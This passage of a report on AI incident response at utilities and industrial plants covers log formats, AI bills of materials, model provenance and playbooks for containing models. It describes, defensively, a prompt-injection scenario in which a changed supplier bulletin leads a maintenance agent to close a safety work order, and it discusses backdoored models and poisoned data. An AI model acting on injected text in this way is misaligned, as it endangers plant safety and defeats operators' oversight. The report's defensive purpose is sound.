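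The team still has to turn a technique into a rule. For the maintenance assistant, it might write a rule that raises an alert when an agent closes a safety work order in the same trace in which it retrieved a document changed in the past seven days. The rule needs the tool calls, the retrieved documents, the trace identifier and the document library's change log. The team has to learn from the plant and a few weeks of trial alerts which orders concern safety, how often suppliers revise bulletins and whether seven days is a sensible window, because ATLAS doesn't include this information.

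ATLAS is also a catalogue of attacks, so it offers little help with model drift or sensor failure. An operator that monitors only for ATLAS techniques could miss the most common causes of a bad forecast.

### How mature are the log formats?

Without a common format, every AI product names its log fields differently, and the SOC has to translate them all. Two open formats now cover AI, but neither produces a complete and stable record by default.

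OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how software reports on its own activity. Its conventions for generative AI name fields for details such as the model, token counts and tool calls. They are still at the "Development" stage, according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on AI cost accounting. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which has little reason to understate the maturity of conventions used by the AI traffic gateway it sells.

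Changes to an unfinished format can disable detection rules. In version 1.37, for example, the field "gen_ai.system" became "gen_ai.provider.name" (Greptime, 2026). A rule that looks for the old name would stop matching without an error message. An operator should pin the version it uses and replay a known bad record through its rules after every update.

The default settings are a bigger problem for investigators. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, prompts or outputs unless the user opts in. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. Under these defaults, the log of the pump 3 incident could show that the assistant called close_work_order, but not which order it closed or what the technician had asked.

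OCSF is designed for security tools. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI activity with fields for the model, token usage and the roles in an exchange, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. Tenzir's documentation of the profile lists the model details as recommended and the message context as only optional. AWS, whose director of security services led the founding of OCSF, expected the International Telecommunication Union to ratify the format as a standard by June. It was still a draft on 25 August, according to the title of the Russian Federation's *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026). AWS also reports that the two projects have begun to work together, which could eventually reduce the translation between formats that SOCs have to do.

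Work on standard log formats for AI helps industrial plants less than offices. OpenTelemetry's conventions are for generative AI, so they don't fit a vibration model whose inputs are all numbers. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise note that international technical standards for AI mostly assume an IT setting. An operator will probably have to define its own simple log format for its predictive models.

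### Privacy and storage

There are good reasons for OpenTelemetry's defaults. Prompts can contain personal data, such as a hospital patient's details or a utility customer's address. At a plant, they can also contain network diagrams and safety settings, which CISA and ASD's ACSC describe as highly valuable to attackers. A full log of prompts would collect this material in one place.

For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of each exchange separately and putting only a reference to it in the log. SOC analysts could then see when an exchange took place and which tools the agent called, but would need further permission to open the text. The operator should also promise staff in writing that it will not use the text to assess their work. A technician who expects a manager to read every question may stop asking, or switch to a private chatbot that the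 operator can't log.

Redaction is a riskier way to protect privacy because software that removes names and addresses may also remove part of an attacker's instruction. Nian and colleagues recommend redaction and encryption among other measures but concede that they haven't established which of these measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

Storage costs depend on what the operator keeps. The record above has 3,900 input tokens, or about 16 kilobytes of text. At 2,000 requests a day, a year of such records would take up about 12 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. Raw sensor data can take up far more space. If 500 vibration sensors each take 10,000 two-byte readings a second, they produce 864 gigabytes a day.

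An operator can keep the summary values that the model received for each pump and overwrite the raw readings after a few days if no alarm has gone off. CoSAI advises deciding during system design how long to keep data. The summaries should last longer than the interval between retrainings, because a team may discover poisoned data only after a new model has learned from it. Once an incident begins, someone must also stop the automatic deletion.

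### Logs held by the provider

Even when the provider holds some of the logs, the operator can record what it sends to the model and what comes back. It often does this through a gateway, a server that all requests to the model pass through. Wang cautions that a gateway can't record planning, document searches or tool use that happen elsewhere. In the pump 3 incident, a gateway might record the question and the answer but not the closure of the work order. Investigators would need the work-order system's own log for that, and they could easily match the two logs only if both included the trace identifier.

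The gateway also has to rely on the provider to report the model's version. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered, so investigators could detect a change of version if the provider reports it accurately. If both fields contained a name such as "assistant-latest", investigators couldn't tell which version answered.

The contract has to cover the records that the provider holds. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set out incident response and audit rights in contracts for cloud services. For an AI product, the operator should name the records it wants, how long the provider must keep them and how quickly it must hand them over. A vague promise of "reasonable assistance" may let the provider wait until after the weekend to reply. A small utility will struggle to negotiate such terms alone, but several utilities that buy the same product could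 ask together.

### How much do complete logs help?

There is little direct evidence on what must be logged. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) simulated an AI agent that handled payment disputes. The agent's failures were diagnosable in 0% of cases without logs of inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete ones. A program generated all the data, including the disputes, the agent's mistakes and the outcome of each diagnosis.

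Lim set the rules for how much evidence a diagnosis needed, so the 0% is close to an assumption. The simulation also compared 20 chosen combinations of access that differed in more than their logs, which may explain some of the improvement. The direction of the result is plausible, but the percentages shouldn't appear in a utility's business case. Still, complete logs of inputs and outputs left about a fifth of failures unexplained, even in a simulation designed so that failures could be explained.

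In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that found 617 security flaws, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they acknowledge that the scan doesn't measure auditability directly. A project's security flaws don't determine whether it keeps good logs. The scan also used a tool that members of the team had built, and it covered no commercial products, which are what most operators buy.

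An operator can test its own logs in an afternoon. It can pick ten actions that an agent took last month and ask an analyst who wasn't involved to find out who requested each one, which documents the agent had read, which version of the model was running and whether anyone approved the action. For a predictive model, the analyst can try to reproduce ten old predictions from the stored readings. Any question the analyst can't answer in this test will be at least as hard to answer during an incident.

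## Can operators find out which models and data their AI systems contain?

A log can show the name and version of the model that answered a request, but not who built that model, which data they trained it on, or whether other products on the site contain it. An operator needs an inventory for that, and its providers have to supply most of the information.

### What an AIBOM adds to a software inventory

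A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions, producers and licences. Advocates of SBOMs usually cite Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common logging component. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the component as a hidden dependency. Organisations without a component list had to check each product for it.

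An SBOM covers the software around a model but reveals little about the model itself. Training data determines an AI system's behavior as much as code does, as Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues point out in *AIGen* (2026). Two vibration models with identical SBOMs can give different answers because their developers trained them on data from different pumps. An AIBOM therefore also covers the model, its datasets and its training. The two main SBOM formats now have fields for this, which CycloneDX added in 2023 and SPDX in 2024.

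In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the member countries' cyber security agencies, including CISA, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 elements in seven clusters. The last column of the table gives examples of how a response team might use them.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Possible use in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
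| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the AIBOM, when and with which tool, and their digital signature | Judge whether the AIBOM is current |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components, producer and version, its data flows, and its intended use | See which outside services receive plant data |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, lineage, known limitations and training method | Find products that contain a compromised model |
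| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, hash, statistics and sensitivity | Find models that learned from poisoned data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory | Find products exposed to a flaw in a library |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, and links to the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities | Check whether the product filters its inputs |
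| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness tests, and operating measures such as uptime and response time | Compare the system's behaviour with normal |

The elements are voluntary, and the working group says that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. The law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts them with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect.

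The AI elements supplement the general ones for all software, which CISA and 17 partner agencies updated on 29 July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The general elements also apply to AI, because AI is software, but CISA and its partners added nothing specific to AI and refer readers to the G7 document. The general elements are no more binding than the G7's. An operator that wants all the information covered by the two documents should ask for both sets.

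Even if a product meets both sets, its documentation would leave out some of what a plant needs to know. The working group considered an element for an AI system's degree of autonomy, which it thought could help assess the impact of a compromise, but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently. For a waterworks, whether a model can move a valve or only email a planner matters more than almost anything in the AIBOM. An AIBOM also describes a product, not an installation, so the operator has to keep its own record of where each product runs, what it controls and how to switch it off.

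### Finding every copy of a compromised model

Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in a widely used open forecasting model, and an electricity utility has to find every place it runs. All the figures in this example are invented. The utility has 120 software and equipment products, 40 of which contain AI. Nine of those contain the compromised model:

- Four contain the original file.
- Three contain a version that the provider fine-tuned (trained further on its own data) and renamed.
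- Two are cloud services that run the model on the provider's servers.

If the utility has complete AIBOMs for all 40 products, an analyst can search them in minutes. The analyst finds the four original copies by searching for the model's hash. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the analyst finds the fine-tuned versions by searching the lineage entries. The AIBOMs for the cloud services list the model as a component. The analyst then checks the utility's own records to see which sites use the nine products.

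Now suppose the utility knows which 40 products contain AI but has AIBOMs for only 25 of them, and 10 of those leave out lineage. The search finds four of the nine affected products, three with the original model and one with a fine-tuned version. Four of the other five have no AIBOM. The fifth has one, but it lists a renamed model with an unfamiliar hash. This product is the most dangerous of the nine because an analyst in a hurry would probably mark it as safe.

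CISA and its partners want an SBOM to be complete enough that a recipient can rule out a vulnerability if the affected component isn't listed. They also ask SBOM authors to state whether they don't know a missing item or are withholding it. An analyst who finds neither statement should treat the item as unresolved. In this example, that means asking about the 10 products with no recorded lineage as well as the 15 with no AIBOM.

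Without AIBOMs or a list of AI products, the utility has to ask about all 120. The table assumes that each enquiry takes an analyst half an hour and that 70% of answers arrive within two weeks.

| | Complete AIBOMs | Partial AIBOMs | No AIBOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected products found on the first day | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Products to ask providers about | 0 | 25 | 120 |
| Analyst time spent asking | 0 hours | 12.5 hours | 60 hours |
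| Affected products still unknown after two weeks, on average | 0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

After two weeks, an operator with a partial inventory is only modestly ahead of one without any, because both are still waiting for providers to reply. The partial inventory helps most on the first day, when staff can isolate four products instead of none.

A utility without AIBOMs can also search its own computers for the model's hash. This would find original copies on machines whose files staff can read, but it would miss fine-tuned versions, cloud services and anything inside a sealed controller. The hash would not help with a poisoned dataset, because many models might have been trained on the same data. For that, the utility would depend on the datasets cluster of an AIBOM.

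### How complete are AIBOMs?

The largest study so far suggests that dataset information is often missing. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. They ran each through an open-source AI bill of materials (AIBOM) generator from OWASP, a software security community. The generator collects what it can from a model's public page and scores the result for completeness out of 100, and the average score was 54.3.

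The score has five parts. In each, the generator divides the number of fields present by the number it looks for and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. Multiplying the average results by those weights shows where the points come from:

| Category | Points available | Average result | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
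| Model card (the developer's description of the model) | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The generator then deducts up to 25% for missing fields that it rates as critical or important. The average final score is about 95% of 57, so most AIBOMs probably received only the smallest penalty, a 5% deduction for missing five or more important fields.

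A score of 54 overstates how much useful information an AIBOM contains. Every AIBOM gets 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and version, which the generator fills in itself. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. The score also counts any field that isn't empty, even if its content is useless. Nearly every AIBOM had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

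The results for individual fields are more useful to an operator. Every AIBOM gave the model's name and version, so an operator could search for a compromised model by name. Only 39% declared any datasets, so a search for a poisoned dataset would find nothing for most of these models. Only 17% described technical limitations, and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. The published results include no figure for lineage, which an operator needs to trace fine-tuned versions.

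Some of the gaps may come from the generator. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and performance metrics, were missing from all 97,940 AIBOMs. Intended use is a standard part of a model card, so it is more likely that the generator didn't extract it or put it in a different field than that every developer left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear.

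In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) found that the same generator missed published information. It found the technical paper for one of the OLMo 2 models but reported the energy consumption as missing, although the paper gives 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining. They then scored 26 models that can write code on how much their developers disclosed about ethical sourcing. The average was 1.77 out of 5 from model cards alone and 2.82 after they followed links to papers and other documents. The scores measure disclosure about ethical sourcing rather than security, but they show how much a tool can miss by reading only the model card. Following links can also introduce errors, because a paper may describe a different version of the model. An analyst who relied on the wrong paper could clear a product that contains a compromised version.

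The Hugging Face study doesn't cover the AI inside most plant equipment. It excluded private models and company registries, and 84% of the models in it generate text. A manufacturer that trained a vibration model on its own test data may know exactly what data it used but not tell its customers. The study is more relevant to products that providers build from public models, because a provider can't pass on the names of datasets that the original developer never declared.

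Operators also have to document the models they train themselves. If a utility retrains a purchased model on its own readings, the provider's AIBOM no longer describes the model in use. Pepe and colleagues built a tool that writes AIBOMs from the records data scientists already keep while training, and uses a language model to fill in the descriptions. In a trial on eight open-source projects, they rated 91% of 124 fields as perfect or good. Nobody has yet tested the tool in industry. The language model sometimes invented details, so a utility that used the tool would need one of its data scientists to check the result.

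### Declared and verified origin

A provider may state that it trained a pump model on five years of readings from 300 pumps. This is a declared origin, and the buyer has to take the provider's word for it. A digital signature doesn't verify the claim, because a signed AIBOM, like a signed log entry, can be intact and still wrong. CISA and its partners likewise leave an SBOM's accuracy and completeness out of the minimum elements and treat them as separate from its signature.

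To verify a model's origin, someone other than the developer has to record what happened during training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform that does this in five steps:

1. An engineer uploads the dataset, the starting model and the settings, but can't run any other code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the software it used.
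3. It computes hashes of the dataset, the finished model and the other files, and puts them in a signed record called an attestation.
4. It generates the AIBOM, links it to the attestation and signs it.
5. A buyer checks the signatures with the platform's public key, then computes the hash of the model it received and compares it with the recorded one.

If the provider later swaps the model, the hashes won't match. Generating the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds after a training run of 231 seconds, so the added time is unlikely to be an obstacle for small models.

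The platform is a proof of concept that handles only classification and regression on tables and images, and it supports only one software framework, TensorFlow. That rules out language models but comes close to what a plant needs to predict pump failures. A more serious limit is that the platform checks a dataset's structure but not whether its contents are trustworthy, so it would sign the record of a poisoned model like any other.

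Verification also moves the buyer's trust from the developer to whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key. A provider that ran the platform would again be vouching for its own work. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Even then, a buyer can check a dataset's hash only if it has the dataset, and many providers would refuse to share it.

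*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from training to the system in use. In its design, developers sign each dataset, the training code, the resulting weights, the configuration and the software that runs the model, and each signed record points back to the ones it came from. An operator can trace these records backwards from a running system to its training data, or forwards from a poisoned dataset to the models trained on it. With the forward trace, the utility could have answered its question directly.

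Safronov and colleagues leave TAIBOM's procedure for revoking signatures to future work. If someone discovers that a signed component was compromised, its signature and every signature that depends on it remain valid until somebody revokes them. Signing all of a very large dataset may also be impractical, so the team mentions the option of signing only a sample of its blocks. If the sample covers a random 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters 50 of them, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the sample contains none of the altered ones. The team compares TAIBOM's features with those of existing formats but reports no trial at an organisation that uses AI.

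Automatic scans of model files may not fill these gaps. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues found in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that most model-sharing sites and software frameworks only partly address the risks of loading a model and often leave the user responsible for them.

Most operators can ask about verified origin without insisting on it. A declared AIBOM is enough to find a compromised model if the provider was honest and careful, as most probably are. Verification is worth paying for when a model directly controls a physical process and its provider relies on training data from many outside sources.

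### What operators can ask of providers

An operator has the most influence before it signs the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They list what operators should ask for, and the right-hand column below adds how each item would be useful.

| What the agencies advise operators to ask for | Why it matters when something goes wrong |
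|---|---|
| Explicit details of the product's AI features | Staff know that the product contains a model at all |
| An SBOM and the supply chain of the models, including who hosts them | Analysts can search for a compromised component |
| Notice if the provider finds that the AI may give improper advice or act inappropriately | Staff learn of a fault before it affects their own plant |
| A policy on how the provider may use, store and transmit the operator's data | Investigators know where plant data may have gone |
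| The ability to run on site or without a constant connection | Staff can cut the connection and keep the equipment running |
| Operator control over turning AI features on and off | Staff can stop the model without stopping the pump |

The third item covers more than an ordinary clause on security vulnerabilities. A model that recommends too little chlorine in very cold water may have no security flaw, so a provider could leave the error unreported without breaching a standard contract.

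Operators should also ask for a new AIBOM whenever the model changes. CISA and its partners recommend a new SBOM for every software version, but they concede that cloud services change so often that issuing one for every change could overwhelm both providers and customers. To avoid this, the provider could publish the current AIBOM at a fixed address, where the operator's software can fetch it automatically. The operator should keep old copies because investigators will need the one that was current on the day of the incident.

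Providers have some good reasons to withhold details of their models and data. A full list of datasets can reveal trade secrets, and a list of components helps an attacker choose a target. CISA and its partners accept that providers may control access and withhold some information, but say a buyer may consider an SBOM incomplete if it lacks essential component data. A reasonable compromise would let the provider keep its list of datasets confidential but require it to tell the operator, within a day of being asked, whether the product contains a named model or dataset. The purchase contract should include this requirement alongside the provider's other duties during an incident.

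A small waterworks is unlikely to get these terms alone, because a manufacturer has little reason to rewrite its standard contract for one customer among thousands. If it can't buy jointly with other utilities, it can still choose a product that lets staff switch the AI off. It may also benefit from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. A manufacturer that already has this file for its European products can send it to an American utility at almost no cost. However, the file may cover only ordinary software and leave out the model's training data.

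### AI that staff use without approval

A technician might paste a network diagram into a free chatbot for a summary, or download an open model to a laptop to sort vibration readings. The operator never bought these tools, so it has no contract or AIBOM for them. A copy of the compromised forecasting model on the technician's laptop would be a tenth case in the utility's search, and it would not be among the 120 products on the utility's list.

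CISA and ASD's ACSC don't estimate how common this is. The outbound traffic logs they recommend would show an engineering workstation sending files to a chatbot. They also recommend data-loss prevention software for prompts, which could block any that contain a safety setting or a network diagram. Neither measure would catch a technician who photographs a control screen with a personal phone, or a model that runs entirely on a laptop. The SOC can look for models on laptops by searching for large files in common model formats, although some of these files will belong to ordinary software.

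The agencies also warn that process data used to train a model, such as pressures and flow rates, may remain accessible in the model for longer than it otherwise would. Deleting a chatbot conversation therefore may not undo the disclosure of data entered in it, so preventing such disclosures is more valuable than detecting them.

A strict ban or close monitoring may push staff towards tools the SOC can't see. The operator will probably learn more by offering an approved assistant and asking staff what they use now and why, while promising not to punish them. If several technicians have been using a chatbot to translate foreign-language manuals, the operator has found a need as well as a risk. It should add the tools staff report to its inventory even if it plans to remove them, because investigators may later need to know where plant data went.

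### Do inventories get used?

Sceptics can fairly object that organisations collect these files and never open them. Standards bodies, governments and security companies have increasingly discussed AIBOMs in recent years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), but Vandendriessche and colleagues report that neither SBOMs nor AIBOMs are widely adopted. They attribute this to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping them up to date. They cite a 2024 survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with SBOMs, which are older and simpler than AIBOMs.

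Official bodies say inventories speed up incident response. France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, makes this claim for AI in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), and CISA and its partners make it for software in general. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026), which alerted American water utilities to the G7 document, also lists incident response among the uses of an SBOM. None of them gives a measurement. The claim is plausible because searching a list is faster than writing to 120 companies, but it depends on the list being current and on someone on shift knowing how to search it.

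The same official bodies accept part of the objection. CISA and its partners write that "An SBOM alone is data about software components", and the G7 working group says that an SBOM for AI isn't enough unless the organisation connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools need a published warning to match against, which security databases usually provide for flaws in software libraries. But a warning that a particular model contains a backdoor may first appear in a research paper or blog post, and an analyst would have to notice it and start the search by hand.

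Speed is a better argument for AIBOMs than saving staff time. With a complete set, the utility in the example could isolate all nine products on the first day instead of waiting for answers. The staff-time argument is weak. Suppose the utility spends two hours a year on each of its 40 AI products, obtaining the AIBOM, checking it and loading it into a search tool. That takes 80 hours a year, and one search saves 60 hours of enquiries, so the utility would need more than one such search a year to break even.

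Operators should start with AI that can affect a physical process, because speed matters most there. A small waterworks can use a spreadsheet with one row per product, listing the model's name and version, who hosts it, what it controls, how to switch it off and whom to call at the provider. Someone should update the spreadsheet whenever a product changes and keep a printed copy in the control room in case the network is down.

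## What should an AI incident response playbook contain?

With that spreadsheet, the night shift knows how to switch a model off and whom to call. A playbook also covers when to switch it off, who may decide, what to save first, and what has to happen before the model goes back into service. An operator with a SOC probably already has playbooks for ransomware and stolen passwords, and much of their content carries over to AI, with gaps in specific steps.

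### The public guides

CoSAI's framework is the fullest public starting point. Its workflow has four phases.

| Phase | What CoSAI asks the team to do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Model the threats to each system, set up logging, train staff, back up models and document indexes, and practise restoring them |
| Detection and analysis | Confirm that the incident is real, classify it, estimate which users and data it affects, set a priority and collect evidence |
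| Containment, eradication and recovery | Copy evidence, limit the damage, remove the cause, test the repair and restore the service in stages |
| Post-incident activity | Hold a review, fix the weaknesses and share the lessons |

These phases resemble the cycle in NIST's 2012 guide. That sequence probably suits a playbook better than the six functions of the current guide, because someone on shift needs steps in order.

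CoSAI also supplies six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out some of the steps. In the sample for prompt injection, software scans for hostile text. The response is to suspend the session if a user typed the text, filter or remove the document if the text was in a retrieved document, or take the agent offline if the text was in an agent's configuration. The last steps are to alert the SOC and log the incident.

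In the pump 3 incident, this playbook would remove the supplier's bulletin but leave the safety work order closed, because it has no step for reversing what the agent has done. It also has no steps for copying evidence or testing the system afterwards. The sample uses a step type that is missing from CoSAI's own list for CACAO, so software that enforces the standard would probably reject it. Operators should treat the samples as outlines.

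Other institutions offer guides that are narrower or shorter. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. It is a good introduction for a SOC but doesn't cover predictive models. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has a guidebook that covers AI failures of any kind. Brennen's presentation of its advice, *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The nine topics it lists for a response policy include who decides, how to reproduce an incident and how to document the handling of evidence, but not how to return a system to service.

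NIST is still developing its advice. *AI Incident Management* describes two planned workstreams, one on cyberattacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. NIST has also drafted a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST (2026).

### When to open the playbook

Ordinary playbooks usually start from a sign of attack, such as a malware alert. There is less agreement about what counts as an incident involving AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes OWASP's observation that no widely accepted definition exists. Google's Jolanda Kumakaw separates cybersecurity incidents, which concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic (Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*). NIST's two workstreams make a similar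 division.

That division is useful for organising guidance but not for an engineer on a night shift, who can't tell whether an attack or a fault has made a demand forecast 6% low. The playbook should therefore start from symptoms. Brennen reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. The sample predates most products built on language models, and some victims may have mistaken an attack for a malfunction. Even so, a playbook used only when there is evidence of an attack would probably miss most failures.

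Thapa and colleagues propose "runtime assurance envelopes" as a subject for research. An envelope defines what an AI component may observe, recommend, change or operate, which limits it must never break, and how uncertain it can be before a person has to decide. An operator can already write a simple version, and each breach then becomes a trigger. For a model that sets chlorine doses, the triggers might be:

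- The dose goes outside its fixed limits.
- The chlorine measured after treatment differs from the expected level by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre for ten minutes.
- The model sends no new value for 60 seconds.
- The provider warns of a fault or a compromise.
- Control-room staff distrust the output and can't explain it.

Some of these triggers can start the fallback automatically. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits.

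The playbook also needs a different severity scale. A SOC might rank an incident by the number of computers or customer records involved, but one small model can add too much of a chemical to a town's water. CoSAI suggests considering how far the damage could spread, the regulatory exposure and the effect on customers. A utility could turn these criteria into four severity levels based on what the AI affects.

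| Level | What the AI affects | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physical process, directly | Start the fallback, then investigate |
| 2 | Decisions that staff make within the same shift | Stop using the advice and check recent decisions |
| 3 | Work planned days or weeks ahead | Put the affected plans on hold and investigate |
| 4 | Office work with no effect on the plant | Follow the ordinary playbook, with the AI evidence added |

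The level should reflect what the system could do, even if it has done nothing harmful yet. The maintenance assistant in the pump 3 incident runs on office computers, but it belongs at level 3 because it can close safety work orders.

### Who may switch the model off

In many ordinary playbooks, the SOC or an incident commander decides whether to disconnect a system. CoSAI gives an example of how to divide the work when the system is a model, in which "responsible" means doing the task and "accountable" means making the final decision.

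| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
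| Write the review | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

CoSAI tells organisations to adapt this matrix, and a utility would have to change a lot of it. The matrix has no column for control-room staff, plant engineers or the AI provider. Under it, the team also consults lawyers about taking a model offline, which is reasonable for a customer chatbot but too slow for a dosing model. In the earlier waterworks example, the decision alone took half of the hour before the water left the site. The engineer who leads the investigation may also have trained the model and be slow to suspect it, so someone else should check the findings.

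For any AI that affects a physical process, the control-room shift supervisor should be able to order the fallback without asking anyone. The SOC can request it, but should not touch the equipment. For office systems, the analyst on duty should be able to revoke an agent's credentials immediately. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the whole field of AI security, also lists clear authority to take disruptive actions among the conditions for an effective response.

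The playbook should make restarting a model harder than stopping it. One person can order the fallback, but a control engineer and whoever tested the model should both approve the return. This makes unnecessary stops more likely, which is acceptable where the fallback is safe and causes little disruption. For other cases, such as stopping a forecasting model during a storm, the playbook should specify when the supervisor must call an engineer before ordering the fallback.

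Brennen's list of topics includes whether to watch an intruder to learn more or cut the intruder off. In a plant, watching is defensible only after staff have made sure the AI can no longer affect the process.

### What to copy before containment

Ordinary playbooks leave out most of what shapes an AI agent's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines compromises that stay dormant in agents until something triggers them. Its list of items to preserve or fingerprint includes the model, startup prompts, plugins, tool definitions, memory databases, document indexes and policy settings. Comparing only the model's weights with a clean copy could miss the parts an attacker is most likely to have changed.

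The list is shorter for a predictive model: the model file, the readings it received, its outputs, its training data, and the settings that filter or average the readings.

The guides disagree about what to do first. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis* and *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) both start by revoking credentials and blocking outbound traffic. The disagreement matters less once the team separates the actions that erase evidence from those that don't. Revoking a password leaves an agent's memory intact, while resetting the memory destroys it. A workable order is:

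1. Move the process to its fallback, and leave the model running with its output disconnected.
2. Revoke the AI's credentials, block its outbound traffic and make shared storage read-only.
3. Copy the memory, documents, settings, logs and model.
4. Reset the memory, delete documents or replace the model.

Copying time is rarely a good reason to delay the fallback. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and needs about 19 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. But its weights normally stay the same while it runs, so they can be copied later as long as nobody replaces the file. An agent's memory may change every minute and should be copied first. A 20-megabyte vibration model copies in under a second, so the conflict between saving evidence and stopping harm is smallest for the models closest to the physical process.

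Sometimes the only way to stop the harm also destroys evidence. In that case, staff should stop the harm and write down the time, the action and the reason. A photograph of the control screen takes a few seconds and may be the best record available.

### How to contain the AI

The first step in an ordinary playbook is usually to disconnect the infected computer. CoSAI lists narrower options for AI, grouped by type of system. The right-hand column adds a problem that each option could cause or leave unsolved at a utility.

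| System | CoSAI's containment measures | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | Check inputs, filter content, reduce the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) | A less random model may give the same wrong answer every time |
| Language model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | These steps destroy evidence unless someone has copied it |
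| Model with a retrieval source | Quarantine the source and validate what the system retrieves | Staff may lose access to manuals they need that night |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that it has only the permissions it needs | A half-finished task may leave equipment or records in an inconsistent state |
| Agent with a retrieval source | Combine the measures above and secure the interfaces between components | More steps mean more time and more chances of a mistake |
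| Predictive model | None listed | The process may depend on the model's output |

CoSAI's plan leaves out predictive models. For these, containment means disconnecting the model's output from the controller or telling staff to ignore it, blocking automatic retraining, and finding out which other systems use its results. The last step is easy to forget. A demand forecast may feed pump scheduling, energy purchases and a maintenance planner, each of which could keep using the last bad value.

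### Switching off the AI without stopping the plant

Dean Parsons of SANS argues in *OT and ICS Incident Response in the Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks* that isolating a controller or a control-room screen at the wrong moment can create unsafe conditions, and that containment in a plant doesn't always mean shutdown. If the team understands the threat, has constrained it and sees no effect on the process, continuing to operate under control may be safer. Parsons is writing about intruders who misuse a plant's own engineering tools, but the argument also fits AI, because a model that may be compromised could still be keeping a process stable.

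Parsons therefore wants engineers to lead the response. SANS sells training in this field, but CISA and ASD's ACSC reach a similar conclusion without that commercial interest. They ask operators to make sure every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also ask operators to add the AI's failure states, and instructions for bypassing or replacing it, to existing safety and incident procedures.

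The agencies leave the detail to each plant. For the chlorine-dosing model, the failure states might look like this.

| Failure state | How the plant detects it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| No output | A timer in the controller runs out after 60 seconds | The controller switches to conventional dosing by itself |
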